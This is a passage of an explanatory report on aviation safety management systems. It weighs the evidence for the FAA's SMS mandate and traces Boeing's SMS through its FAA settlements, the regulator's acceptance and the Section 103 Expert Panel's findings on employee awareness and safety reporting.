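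In two of the proposal's other examples, the operators were already ignoring rules. An air tour company in Alaska required both the pilot and a flight scheduler to agree that a flight was safe, but they did not follow that policy before a 2015 crash that killed nine people. A helicopter company in Hawaii had let required inspections lapse. The FAA argues that the records an SMS generates would help its inspectors catch such companies. This argument for oversight is reasonable, but a company that ignores its own flight policy may well ignore its SMS too.

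The final rule added ten accidents from 2020 and 2021 that an SMS might have prevented. One was the January 2020 helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, which killed nine people. The operator already had an SMS but, according to the NTSB (2024), lacked a documented policy and safety assurance evaluations, which made the system less effective. The crash supports the claim that a well-run SMS might have helped, but it also shows that accidents can happen at companies with an SMS. A fair count would include every accident at companies with and without an SMS.

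Participants in the voluntary program reported some encouraging results to the FAA. One said its managers now took formal action on new low-risk issues in less than 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. Another reported a substantial drop in the major categories of risk it tracked. Faster decisions are a plausible benefit and easy to measure. But these companies had chosen to adopt an SMS, and the FAA did not compare them with similar companies that had not.

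### Compliance, opinions and accidents

The broadest review of the research available to the FAA was already more than ten years old. Thomas (2012) wrote *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents in aviation, shipping and rail. Thomas searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 reported a quantitative test relevant to whether safety management systems reduce accidents. Only 14 of the 37 concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes such as air crashes or chemical explosions. The other 23 were about injuries to workers.

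The studies were mostly weak. Sixteen were surveys without a comparison group, 17 compared groups of organizations that might have differed in many other ways, and one was a randomized trial. The review's discussion concludes that even the latest research could not adequately answer whether safety management systems reduce accidents. This fits the evidence better than the review's summary, which states that they do appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. Darby (2013) introduced the review to readers of the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine in *SMS Under the Microscope*, asking whether the concept had been "oversold".

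Part of the difficulty is that researchers used "effectiveness" to mean different outcomes. Some measured whether an organization had the right procedures. In the randomized trial, which covered 15 American manufacturing sites, LaMontagne and colleagues (2004) found that an intervention improved aspects of safety programs, such as worker involvement, but they did not report whether it reduced injuries. Hurst and colleagues (1996) compared scores from a standardized audit of safety management with safety outcomes at hazardous industrial sites in Europe. The scores did not predict injuries that led to lost working time or leaks of dangerous material, but they did predict, to some extent, the accident rates that people reported in surveys.

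Eighteen of the 37 studies relied only on what people said about safety. In one of the few from aviation, Remawi and colleagues (2011) found that employees in the United Arab Emirates had better attitudes toward unsafe acts where their organization had introduced an SMS. But surveys that ask the same people about both management and safety can produce a correlation even if the SMS has no effect, because an employee who likes the company may rate both highly. Thomas considered this a serious weakness in much of the research.

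The remaining 19 studies used more objective measures, and 15 of these dealt with worker safety. Their results were mostly favorable. Bottani and colleagues (2009), for example, found that Italian manufacturers with an SMS averaged about 7 accidents a year, compared with 15 at manufacturers without one. Researchers also found lower accident rates at certified paint manufacturers in Taiwan and certified chemical companies in India, but researchers disagreed about which parts of a system mattered. Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research on worker safety, accepted only 13 of more than 4,000 papers, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against these systems.

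That leaves four studies with objective data from industries where the main concern is a catastrophic accident. One was Hurst's disappointing test of the audit. In another, Mearns and colleagues (2003) found that British offshore oil and gas installations with stronger management commitment and health promotion had fewer accidents. Across a range of American industries, Elliott and colleagues (2008) found only weak evidence that a site's record on everyday injuries predicted its record on major accidents. If that is right, even good evidence that an SMS prevents cuts and falls would be weak evidence that it prevents disasters.

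### Later studies of certified companies

More recent research has better data but still concerns worker safety. Much of it examines OHSAS 18001, a standard for certifying companies' occupational health and safety management systems. Heras-Saizarbitoria et al. (2019) noted that very few researchers had tested how certification related to outcomes such as workplace accident rates.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. They used an event study, which compares a company's performance around an event with the performance expected without it. Safety performance, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved significantly after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one step quickly spreads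 to others. Aircraft manufacturing seems to fit that description, so this is probably the most encouraging result for the FAA's case, although it does not show that the products became safer.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines whether certification identifies safer workplaces. A working-paper version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes combining records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government data on individual injuries. According to Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, one of the research's two main conclusions was that certification attracts organizations that are already safer. Any simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies, including the one among Italian manufacturers, will therefore tend to overstate how much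 an SMS improves safety. Bureau Veritas nonetheless presents the research as showing that management systems make workplaces safer.

### Why the effect on air safety is hard to measure

Voluntary adoption makes a fair comparison difficult, but a mandate leaves no companies without an SMS for comparison. All US airlines had an acceptable system by 2018. Comparing accident rates before and after the mandate is also inconclusive, because the FAA observed in 2015 that the airline accident rate had already fallen substantially over the previous ten years. A further fall might be due to SMS, or to better aircraft, better training or whatever caused the earlier decline.

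Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate improvement quickly. The FAA found 11 design and production accidents in five years. If universal SMS adoption prevented a third of them, the expected number would fall to about seven. But if accidents occur independently and the true average remains 11, chance alone will produce seven or fewer in about one five-year period out of seven, so an analyst who saw a drop to seven could not confidently credit the SMS. A real evaluation would be harder, because someone would have to decide which new accidents to include, probably knowing which companies had an SMS.

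Researchers can collect more data by counting less serious events, such as defects found in the factory or hazards that employees report. But a rise in reports may mean either that the factory has become more dangerous or that employees have become more willing to speak up. Elliott also found a weak link between everyday injuries and major accidents, so counts of less serious events may not be a good measure of the risk of major ones.

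Almost none of the evidence concerns the design and manufacture of safe aircraft. Thomas's review included nine manufacturing studies, all about harm to workers, and three aviation studies. The aviation studies covered employees' attitudes in the United Arab Emirates, opinions about airline safety management in Taiwan, and maintenance errors in Australia. None compared the accident rates of companies with and without an SMS. Lo's and Viswanathan's teams used large datasets to study manufacturers or other workplaces, but a factory can have an excellent injury record and still deliver a faulty aircraft, because a mistake such as leaving a joint loose usually doesn't injure the technician. For aircraft design and manufacturing, the FAA had its 11 accidents, accounts from volunteers and an argument from principle.

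### The paperwork objection

Sceptics worry that an SMS will create paperwork without improving safety. NBAA (2023), commenting on the proposed rule, questioned whether its complex requirements would tangibly benefit small operators and said they could harm their business. MARPA complained that the rule duplicated design and production companies' existing obligations. Thomas argued more generally that companies have limited money for safety, while the list of things an SMS should contain keeps growing. If nobody knows which components matter, each addition may take time and effort away from something more useful.

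The FAA told MARPA that existing rules and Part 5 cover different things. An engine maker must already analyze a new engine to show that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely. Part 5 also requires it to consider whether adopting a new way of designing engines could lead to unsafe ones. For small companies, the agency again pointed to simple tools such as notebooks. These are fair answers to the charge of duplication and to some of the concern about cost, but they do not address the possibility that people will complete the records without changing how they work.

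Defenders of SMS also appeal to common sense. Thomas repeats the old observation that nobody has ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. The analogy works for individual activities such as investigating a failure, since a company has to find the cause to prevent a recurrence and hardly needs a trial to justify looking for it. It is less convincing for a whole package of policies, committees, training and audits, because nobody can observe an SMS working as directly as they can observe a parachute.

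The NTSB sees the poor results at some companies as a reason to demand more. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, welcomed the 2024 rule as a requirement to use "proven strategies", a stronger claim than the FAA made that week. The board pointed out that few companies had joined the voluntary programs, despite the FAA's promotion, and that the Calabasas operator had declined to take part even after the crash. A mandate solves the problem of companies that refuse to join, but it is much less certain that it can make a reluctant company use its SMS well. The ATSB has since begun a safety study of the limitations of SMS at airlines, after several investigations found significant problems with how companies implemented and used their systems.

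Others blame a weak safety culture when an SMS disappoints. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, safety culture specialist Mark Fleming shared ICAO's view of the importance of safety culture, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A weak culture may explain some failures, but it can also become an excuse. If people call a system effective only when no accident follows, no accident can count as evidence against it. In 2006 Rosenthal and colleagues reviewed management systems for preventing chemical accidents and found that accidents had fallen less than expected. Most practitioners still believed in the approach and concluded that companies had not adopted "effective" systems.

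A regulator can avoid this circularity by deciding in advance what a working SMS should achieve. For example, it could limit how long managers may take to act on a serious hazard report, or how often a fault may return after the company has declared it fixed. Nobody has yet shown that meeting such targets prevents air crashes, but a regulator could use them to detect a failing SMS before an aircraft fails.

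## How Boeing built its system, from company and regulator documents

In July 2009, before drafting a rule, the FAA asked the aviation industry in a notice, *Safety Management System* (2009), whether it should require safety management systems. Boeing replied that it would rather adopt one voluntarily. The Expert Panel reprinted some of Boeing's answers in its 2024 report to the FAA.

Boeing said it embraced the principles of SMS but that the benefits to its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small". It said its existing processes already collected and recorded safety data throughout a product's life. It preferred that companies adopt SMS voluntarily until it became normal practice and a regulation was unnecessary. If the FAA did write one, Boeing wanted it to be flexible, and its "first and foremost concern" was that a rule might disrupt systems that already worked. It saw more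 promise in common standards for recording and sharing safety information between companies and regulators.

Other commenters were much harsher. The Aircraft Electronics Association called the FAA's approach "an excessive, unwarranted and unjustified administrative burden", as AVweb reported. Boeing got much of the flexibility it wanted, since Part 5 lets companies build on their existing procedures. The weak point in Boeing's argument was its claim that those procedures were working.

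### The 2015 settlement

In December 2015, the FAA and Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing Commercial Airplanes, the business that makes airliners. The case numbers run from 2010 to 2015. According to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), most of the cases involved "apparent failures of corrective action", meaning that Boeing's fixes for known problems seemed not to have worked. Safety assurance is meant to catch this kind of failure. Boeing admitted no violation, and Boeing (2015) said in a press statement that most of the matters dated back years. That timing places many of them soon after the company had told the FAA that its systems were effective.

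Under the agreement, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it missed its commitments over the five years from 1 January 2016. Safety management was first on a list of 12 areas for improvement. Boeing had already adopted an SMS plan, which became part of the agreement and had to treat design, planning, production and maintenance as one system. Boeing also promised to follow an SMS manual, which the FAA had reviewed and found would meet the intent of ICAO's Annex 19 "when fully implemented".

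From April 2016, Boeing had to use the FAA's risk model for large aircraft to assess every safety issue identified by its own safety boards or the FAA, and submit the results within ten business days. It also had to find each issue's root cause, test a solution, put it in place and check that the improvement lasted. By 2017 its internal auditors had to compare practices across factories, and by 2018 the company had to assess the risks of every process they audited.

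The main text sets dates for these tasks but not for completing the SMS, leaving any schedule for that to the attached plan. The public copy also has most of the numerical targets blacked out, such as the share of certification plans that the FAA should be able to accept on first submission, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the targets were.

In February 2021 the FAA enforced the agreement by charging Boeing $5.4 million of the deferred $24 million. The FAA (2021) announced that Boeing had missed some of its targets and that some of its managers had not given enough priority to complying with regulations. It did not specify in the announcement whether any of the missed targets concerned the SMS. The size of the charge is not a good measure of how far Boeing fell short, because the agreement left the amount largely to the FAA's discretion.

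### In what sense the system was voluntary

The FAA classed Boeing's system as a voluntary SMS. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), its report on an accident to a new Boeing 737, says that the FAA "had required" Boeing to create one through the settlement. Both descriptions are accurate. The FAA's program calls an SMS "voluntary" if no regulation requires the company to have one, and none applied to manufacturers at the time. But Boeing had signed a contract to implement one, with 13 cases pending and a large penalty if it defaulted.

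In the agreement, the FAA praised companies that act voluntarily and credited Boeing with investing beyond what regulations required. But it also required Boeing to use the SMS plan in all its work to comply with the main design, production and delegation rules. If regulations later required SMS, Boeing would change the plan to match.

A contract like this gives a regulator less power than a rule. The FAA could collect at most half of the $24 million for failures in the first two and a half years and at most half for later failures, and it agreed not to punish the same failure under both the contract and the regulations. The contract expired at the end of 2020. From then until Part 5 covered manufacturers, Boeing had no general legal duty to keep its SMS, but abandoning it would have made little sense because Congress had just ordered the FAA to write a rule requiring manufacturers to have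 one.

The FAA soon wrote the SMS into another settlement anyway. Under the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted a penalty of about $27.2 million for three more cases, one of them over sensors in 737 MAX aircraft. The FAA deferred $10.2 million of this on condition that Boeing completed a list of corrective actions. They included three risk assessments under Boeing's own SMS procedures:

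- whether it oversaw its suppliers properly, including whether it had enough staff to do so
- whether it had adequate controls for installing equipment supplied by airlines and design changes certified by other companies
- whether it was ready to increase production of the 737

The FAA also told Boeing to apply SMS risk principles in its procedure for handling quality escapes, and gained the right to see Boeing's assessments at least 30 days before any increase in an airliner's production rate. So by 2021 the agency was relying on the SMS for decisions about the factory. Specialists could do these assessments without assembly workers ever using the SMS.

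### From the 737 MAX crashes to FAA acceptance

Both 737 MAX crashes happened while the 2015 agreement was in force. The agreement's SMS plan covered design, so in principle it extended to hazards like the software's reliance on one sensor. The documents do not show how much of the plan Boeing was using when it made the relevant design decisions, so the crashes are weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of a working SMS.

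After the second crash, Boeing's board set up a committee to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. It met from April to August 2019. On the committee's advice, Boeing moved its roughly 50,000 engineers into one organization under the chief engineer and created a separate group for product safety. Boeing also announced that it would extend its SMS to the whole company. The agreement had taken effect more than three years earlier, but the Expert Panel describes the SMS as "then under development".

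The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* refers to the SMS program that Boeing "committed to in 2019", although the airliner business had made its commitment in 2015. The FAA probably gives the later date because Boeing promised in 2019 to include its defense and services businesses.

According to the NTSB, the FAA accepted the airliner business's SMS in December 2020, and the system became operational in June 2021. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022) also dates acceptance to December 2020 and says that the FAA completed an evaluation in July 2021. A slide in Freeman and Coolen's *Boeing Safety Management System* (2023) instead dates FAA approval of the voluntary program to December 2021. Freeman was Boeing's vice president for SMS, but the Expert Panel, the NTSB and Boeing's own earlier report all give 2020, so the later date is most likely a mistake.

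### The policy and the people in charge

Boeing's executives signed an SMS policy that committed the company to a positive safety culture, a just culture, risk reduction and continuous improvement. A later revision, published by Boeing (2025), fits on one page and makes 11 commitments. Employees must report any safety hazard and should be able to do so without fear of retaliation. The company promises to define everyone's responsibilities and to provide enough people, tools and training. It also promises to use "actionable key performance metrics and targets", but the policy does not list any. Part 5 requires measurable objectives, so Boeing must set them out elsewhere to comply.

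The accountable executive is Boeing's chief executive, who has the control over money and staff that Part 5 requires. In January 2021 the company created the post of Chief Aerospace Safety Officer and appointed Michael Delaney. His job was to strengthen safety practices and culture and to develop a company-wide safety strategy. Boeing says it deliberately kept his office separate from day-to-day business, and that he sat on the Executive Council and reported regularly to the board and its Aerospace Safety Committee.

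According to the Expert Panel, the safety officer reported to the chief engineer. This arrangement was awkward because all of Boeing's engineers also answered to the chief engineer, and the 2019 international review had called for a safety function independent of the design organization. A safety officer who thought a design was dangerous might have had to challenge their boss's department. The officer's direct access to the board committee of independent directors reduced this problem but did not remove it.

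### How the SMS fitted into existing safety work

Boeing had been reviewing safety problems long before it had an SMS. The 2015 agreement mentions a Safety Review Board that identified safety issues, and Boeing ran a program to monitor the safety of aircraft in service. According to Freeman and Coolen, the older program is meant to check whether the product is operating as intended, while the SMS is meant to check whether the system that designs, builds and operates products is working as intended. In the wrench example, the older program would cover the loose joints and the SMS would cover the calibration of tools.

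By 2022, senior managers met every week to review all actual and potential safety reports. Boeing said the heads of the business units, the chief engineer and FAA representatives attended. Such a meeting makes it harder for a division to keep a known problem to itself, but only if somebody has reported the problem.

Boeing executives told the NTSB that the company would begin a risk assessment after the same kinds of events that Part 5 specifies. An employee's report, a revised process document or a customer could prompt an assessment. Staff then chose a method suited to the hazard's complexity, set a target for the remaining risk and monitored whether the controls met it.

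The executives said that Boeing was new to this way of assessing risk but routinely used a modified version before changing its production rate. In that review, Boeing examined the health of the production system, drew up a baseline schedule, identified everything the change would affect and assessed the risks.

### Bow-tie analysis

For some hazards, Boeing draws a diagram called a bow-tie. An unwanted event goes in the middle. Lines fan out from it to the threats that could cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Analysts then mark the controls on each line, with those that should prevent the event on the left and those that should limit its harm on the right.

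Freeman and Coolen describe a chain in which a design error leads to an incorrect fastener, then loose wiring, then an in-flight caution that requires an emergency procedure. If an analyst puts "loose wiring" at the knot, the bow-tie might contain the following lines. The controls and the additional threats and consequences are invented.

| Side | What could happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An engineer specifies the wrong fastener | A second engineer reviews the drawing |
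| Threat | A supplier sends the wrong fastener | Staff check parts when they arrive |
| Threat | A technician leaves the right fastener loose | An inspector checks the finished work |
| Consequence | A caution appears in flight | Pilots follow an emergency procedure |
| Consequence | A bare wire causes sparks | A circuit breaker cuts the power |

The layout makes gaps easy to see. The inspector checks the work only against the drawing, so the design review is the only control on the first line. An engineer who sees this might add a test of the assembled wiring. The diagram is less useful for judging whether a control works. It would look the same if the inspector were always too busy to check, so Boeing would need data from the factory to find out whether the checks are done.

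Freeman and Coolen also describe how Boeing used a bow-tie with an airline that had received a misconfigured system. Boeing and the airline had different views of where the system began and ended, and they used different risk matrices, as Part 5 allows. To work on the problem together, they needed a common language for risks and controls. Freeman and Coolen suggest a national or international register of shared risks as a further step.

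### Training and reporting

According to Boeing, employees completed an introductory SMS course in 2021 and more detailed training on safety risk management by the first quarter of 2022. Boeing said in its 2022 sustainability report that more than 128,000 employees had completed SMS training since 2020. That figure counts only course completions, and the Expert Panel later criticized the training and procedures as complex and confusing.

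In August 2019 Boeing launched Speak Up, a confidential online channel for employees to report safety concerns and suggest improvements. It replaced an earlier channel called SHEAR. In May 2021 the company added "Seek, Speak & Listen", a set of habits meant to encourage people to ask for other views, raise concerns and learn from one another. Boeing was also preparing a website where employees could find and share safety information.

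### What FAA acceptance tested

The FAA had set out the basis for acceptance in a letter to two manufacturers' associations, AIA and GAMA, which had written NAS 9927, a standard for voluntary systems. The FAA said it would assess "the processes and procedures" of a company's SMS against the main section of that standard. A company that passed would receive a letter acknowledging that it had successfully implemented an SMS. The FAA would use a separate oversight model to judge how the company performed afterwards.

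The phrase "successfully implemented" therefore went beyond what the FAA had undertaken to check. The Expert Panel says the FAA's acceptance meant that Boeing's airliner business had implemented an SMS that met the intent of Part 5, NAS 9927 and Annex 19. But by the NTSB's dates, the FAA accepted the system six months before it became operational. In December 2020 the FAA could have examined Boeing's manuals, organization and procedures, but it could not have seen the finished system in use, especially on the factory floor.

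According to Boeing, the FAA determined in a July 2021 evaluation that the SMS was "meeting regulatory expectations and operating as intended". This was potentially much stronger evidence, but the system had been operational for only about a month, so staff would have had little time to find a hazard, introduce a control and learn whether it worked. The FAA now waits at least a year after verification before it evaluates a mandatory SMS.

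"As intended" is also a flexible standard. Boeing told the NTSB that it was aiming for full integration on the production line in about 2025, so the SMS could have been operating as intended in 2021 without having reached the 737 line. It still had not fully reached that line when the door plug accident happened in January 2024. None of the FAA inspectors interviewed by the NTSB had audited the SMS specifically. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had not assessed the system's effectiveness, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict Boeing's account, because an SMS can operate as intended without reducing risk.

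Boeing's SMS was accepted first and evaluated later, which seems to have been normal in the voluntary program. Slides from Pratt & Whitney, shared by GAMA (2024), also list the letter of acceptance and the performance evaluation as separate steps. Under Order 8120.24, the FAA now verifies and evaluates a voluntary SMS before accepting it. The FAA's oversight order, *Order 8120.25*, took effect in September 2025 and gives staff a method for assessing how effective and mature an SMS is. When it took effect, Boeing's system had been operational for more than four years.

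### Boeing's own account as evidence

On 24 February 2021, Boeing responded to the inspector general's review of how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. Its statement, reprinted by ASDNews (2021), cited "implementation of an enterprise Safety Management System" as an example of progress already made. The airliner business's SMS was not yet operational, but the statement was not false, because work on the system was well under way and "implementation" can describe anything from writing a manual to using it on every shift. On 25 February, the FAA announced the $5.4 million penalty for missing targets in the 2015 agreement.

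Company documents are fairly reliable on matters that others can check. The FAA would have known if Boeing had made up the safety officer's post or the FAA's acceptance. These documents can also be revealing when they don't flatter the company. Boeing had little to gain publicly by saying in 2009 that it expected small benefits from an SMS, and its 2023 slides openly discuss a misconfigured system that reached an airline.

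The same documents are much weaker evidence of results. Boeing reported in 2022 that it had investigated and resolved "hundreds of inquiries" made through Speak Up, and that many had led to better ways of working. It did not say how many reports it had received, how long they took to resolve or how many concerned product safety. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, Boeing resolved fewer than one inquiry for every hundred employees it had trained. Most people may have taken their concerns straight to a manager, as the policy allowed, or they may have doubted that a report would help or feared that it would harm them. Boeing's published figures do not show which explanation is right, but its employees could say, and the Expert Panel began interviewing them in 2023.

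## What interviews and surveys found about Boeing employees' understanding

Congress created the Expert Panel through section 103 of the 2020 aircraft certification act, the same law that ordered the FAA to write an SMS rule for manufacturers. The panel had to review any company with an ODA to design and produce large airliners, which meant Boeing Commercial Airplanes. Congress set it three main questions:

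- How far did the company's safety management foster the kind of safety culture that ICAO describes?
- Had the company succeeded in instilling "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in the employees and contractors who support its delegated certification work?
- Was the company capable of making sound decisions about that work?

The panel could also consider other safety matters, but Congress did not ask it to investigate particular accidents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Eight of the findings and 17 of the recommendations concern the SMS.

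The members had different interests. Six represented unions, including one for airliner assembly workers and one for aircraft designers. Five worked for the FAA, among them the manager of its Boeing certification office. The rest came from NASA, four airlines, four other manufacturers, a law firm and two universities. One of the academics was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer at MIT whose sister died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. All 24 members agreed to the final text. Unions, Boeing's regulator and Boeing's customers seldom sign the same criticism, so their agreement makes the report more credible, although the need for it may also have led to some vague wording.

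### How the panel gathered its evidence

The panel first met in the week of 1 March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Members met for at least two hours a week and divided the work among three teams.

The documentation team analyzed more than 100 policies and procedures. Boeing supplied over 4,000 pages in all. The survey team studied seven surveys by Boeing, the machinists' union (IAM) and the engineers' union (SPEEA). It classified the responses as positive or negative and focused more on what people felt than on the totals.

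The third team conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each over 11 weeks. It met Boeing employees, from assembly workers to senior executives and a board member, at six Boeing sites or online. De Luis later told senators that the panel had interviewed 250 Boeing employees, but the published total also includes FAA staff, and the panel did not say how many interviewees worked for Boeing.

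### What employees knew

The panel found from its interviews and the two unions' surveys that many Boeing employees did not show that they knew about the company's SMS efforts, their purpose or their procedures.

Three members of the expert panel gave more detail at a Senate hearing on 17 April 2024, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). De Luis said the interviewers had asked people which safety metric they were working toward and how they knew they were doing something safe. Employees knew about production metrics but were baffled by the question about safety. He said Boeing's documents satisfied all of ICAO's requirements, but using them to teach a mechanic was like teaching a child to drive from the statute book instead of the driver's manual.

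Tracy Dillinger, a NASA psychologist on the panel, told the senators that 95 percent of respondents to one survey did not know who the chief of safety was. She did not identify the survey or say how many people answered it. The figure is a poor test of an SMS, because a technician can report a loose joint without knowing an executive's name. Dillinger's narrower point was that employees need to know whom to approach when the normal channels fail.

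The panel's standard was close to that of Part 5. Employees had to be aware of their role in the SMS and able to perform it, even if they never used its vocabulary. By that standard, employees could be excused for not recognizing the term, but being unable to say how they know their work is safe is more serious.

Boeing's manuals set out the duties of people with specific SMS jobs, but most employees had to infer their own role from documents about general conduct. The panel knew of no document that put the top-level requirements into the language people used at work. This suggests that employees' limited understanding of the system was at least partly due to how Boeing explained it.

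### Manuals, training and metrics

The panel found that Boeing had put most of its effort into safety risk management, some into safety policy, and less into safety assurance and safety promotion. The limited work on safety promotion, which includes training, probably explains much of the confusion.

The documents were also long, complicated and constantly changing. When Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the change only as "Major Rewrite" and marked no individual revisions. Employees would have had to compare the two versions to see what had changed. The panel concluded that the volume of documents and the unexplained changes had confused employees and delayed the development of the SMS.

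The panel credited Boeing with making its SMS training more relevant to employees' daily work. Boeing required all employees to take an SMS course each year from 2021 to 2023. The course developers told the panel that the first course was academic, the second was more personal, and the third used scenarios.

Boeing measured the training by counting how many people had completed it, and its measures included no test of competence. Executives' long-term incentive program also required them to complete SMS training. So Boeing could truthfully report high completion figures while the panel, which was appointed under an act of Congress, kept meeting employees who could not explain SMS. A short test at the end of each course, repeated a few months later, would have alerted the company to the problem long before the panel did.

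Boeing also had an SMS dashboard with performance indicators for safety goals. Few employees knew about the various measures or how they differed, and some managers didn't know either. Even the panel's specialists, who had months to study the question, could not tell which indicators belonged to the SMS and which came from older tracking systems.

### Two safety systems side by side

Boeing deliberately kept its older tracking systems. In 2009, its main concern about an SMS rule was that it might disrupt existing safety processes. More than a decade later, employees told the panel that the SMS should run in parallel with those processes without disrupting them. Boeing's procedures described the SMS as the overarching safety program but separated its activities from those of the long-standing Safety Review Board.

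There is a good argument for being cautious about replacing the older processes. Engineers had used them for years to deal with problems in aircraft already in service, and switching to an unfamiliar system could have created new hazards. But keeping them left employees with two sets of procedures and measures, and no complete plan for resolving conflicts between them. The panel asked Boeing to establish where the older processes overlapped with the SMS and to deal with the conflicts and gaps, but did not tell it to abolish the older processes.

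The arrangement also made the SMS look temporary. Employees in every discipline and some FAA staff doubted that it would last. De Luis said he had often heard that Boeing would go back to its old ways once attention moved elsewhere. Such doubts can be self-fulfilling, because a mechanic who expects a program to disappear has little reason to learn how it works.

Boeing had detailed procedures for using its SMS to evaluate product safety decisions. The company also applied the SMS to some business decisions, but had no detailed procedure for identifying which ones affected safety or for evaluating them, so someone had to recognize a safety problem before the SMS could help analyze it.

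De Luis described a possible example in a written answer to the Senate Commerce Committee, though he did not connect it to this finding. He said many experienced engineers had recently left Boeing because staying would have cost them a significant part of their retirement savings. If a pension policy causes the people who know how to check a design to leave all at once, it may affect safety more than many of the technical changes that go through a formal risk assessment.

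The panel also looked at executive pay. In 2022 product safety was one of five operational performance measures and accounted for about 4 percent of the annual incentive award. This small share suggests that the formula gave executives little financial reason to put safety ahead of other goals. It doesn't prove that they neglected safety, since the company also considered safety when it assessed individual performance.

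### Concerns that stayed with a manager

Boeing's main SMS document named Speak Up as a preferred way to report concerns, but employees told the panel they would rather go to their manager. They did not understand which reporting system to use for which concerns, and they distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity. Employees who submitted a report did not always learn the outcome.

Telling a manager is often the quickest way to fix a problem, and the panel accepted that it might work well. But the panel was concerned because managers did not consistently enter these reports into the SMS, and it could not verify that they recorded and resolved them systematically. The published evidence does not show how many concerns were lost in this way. De Luis told the senators that this matters even when the manager solves the problem, because workers on another production line may be having the same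 trouble and, without a record, nobody will connect the two cases.

He gave an example from an area where staff checked aircraft before FAA inspectors saw them. The staff said they most often found debris left in the aircraft. They reported it, cleaned it up and moved on. Somebody else was supposed to trace the source, but the debris kept appearing. This is one anecdote from one interview, but it closely resembles the corrective action failures covered by the 2015 settlement between the FAA and Boeing.

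Some employees were also afraid to report safety concerns. The panel found that some hesitated because the manager who decided on their pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate their reports. De Luis said several interviewees believed they had missed a raise or been moved to another job after raising a concern. The panel did not publish any investigation of these cases.

To address these problems, the panel recommended more independent investigations, prompt feedback to employees who file reports, and a process for recording concerns that employees raise informally with managers. It also wanted every Boeing site to have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA, a company and a union run jointly. Boeing already had one with the machinists in Washington State. In de Luis's example of how such a program might work, a mechanic who cannot remember installing the locking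 pins on an aircraft panel reports the possible mistake without fear of being fired. The airline makes sure the aircraft is safe, and then everyone looks for weaknesses in the process or the training. According to de Luis, some panel members argued that a company with a properly working SMS would not need this program, and he agreed but did not think Boeing had such an SMS.

### From "top priority" to "our foundation"

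In its April 2022 SMS policy, Boeing wrote "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023 it changed this to "safety is our foundation". It kept the new wording when executives signed the policy again in January 2024 and when it revised the policy in March 2025.

Seven months before the change, the FAA had proposed the code of ethics that calls safety the "highest priority". The panel noted the contrast but did not accuse Boeing of weakening its commitment to safety. It also acknowledged that a regulator might find it hard to enforce such a phrase in day-to-day operations.

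The new wording is not obviously worse. Dillinger told the senators that Bryan O'Connor, a former chief of safety at NASA, used to say, "Safety isn't the mission, it's how we do the mission," which is close to calling safety a foundation. But the older phrase makes clearer what employees should do when safety conflicts with the schedule. The policy's wording does not by itself show that Boeing would fail to comply with Part 5, because the company could put the required statement in another part of its code of ethics.

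De Luis said employees heard that safety was the number one priority but saw that this was true only while they were meeting production targets. The panel asked Boeing for evidence of its commitment to safety above all other priorities. In the documents, surveys and interviews, it found no objective evidence of the commitment Boeing described.

### What the panel recommended

The panel made these recommendations on the SMS:

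| Subject of the finding | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Employees' knowledge (8) | Explain the SMS in terms each group uses; measure awareness at each site; hold regular surveys and act on the results |
| Uneven development (9) | Develop all four components |
| Complicated documents (10) | Adapt documents to their readers; involve the unions more |
| SMS Champions (11) | Expand the program to all sites and organizations |
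| Metrics (12) | Adapt metrics to each worksite and role; check that the indicators work |
| Doubts about permanence (13) | Set measurable long-term objectives; report progress; compare the SMS with those of others; use feedback from outside; resolve conflicts with older processes |
| Business decisions (14) | Write procedures for choosing and evaluating decisions that affect safety |
| FAA oversight (15) | The FAA should prepare its staff to oversee manufacturers' systems and agree measures of success with industry |

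The Champions program was one of the things the panel admired. Boeing taught SMS principles to groups of employees, who then taught their coworkers. This is a sensible way to make up for the unreadable manual, because a colleague can explain a risk assessment using a job that both of them know.

Some of these recommendations would be easy to check. An outsider could ask to see Boeing's procedure for business decisions or its latest figures on awareness at each site. The panel's recommendation on the four components, "Mature all pillars of SMS", is much less useful because Boeing could claim to be doing so indefinitely. The panel gave the company six months to produce an action plan with milestones, but the FAA's administrator cut this to 90 days.

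### How far the evidence can be trusted

The panel published no percentages for its interview findings, only words such as "many" and "a majority", so it is unclear whether the problem affected slightly more than half of the workforce or nearly everyone. De Luis said at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing that the panel had no power to conduct a statistically significant review, and that he was recounting anecdotes.

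The panel did not publish how it selected people to interview, and Boeing arranged the logistics. The interviewers also developed their criteria for evaluating the answers after the interviews, which is common in exploratory research but gives researchers more freedom to find what they expect. These weaknesses were more serious than the number of interviews. If the panel had asked 250 randomly chosen Boeing employees the same question, the margin of error would have been only about six percentage points.

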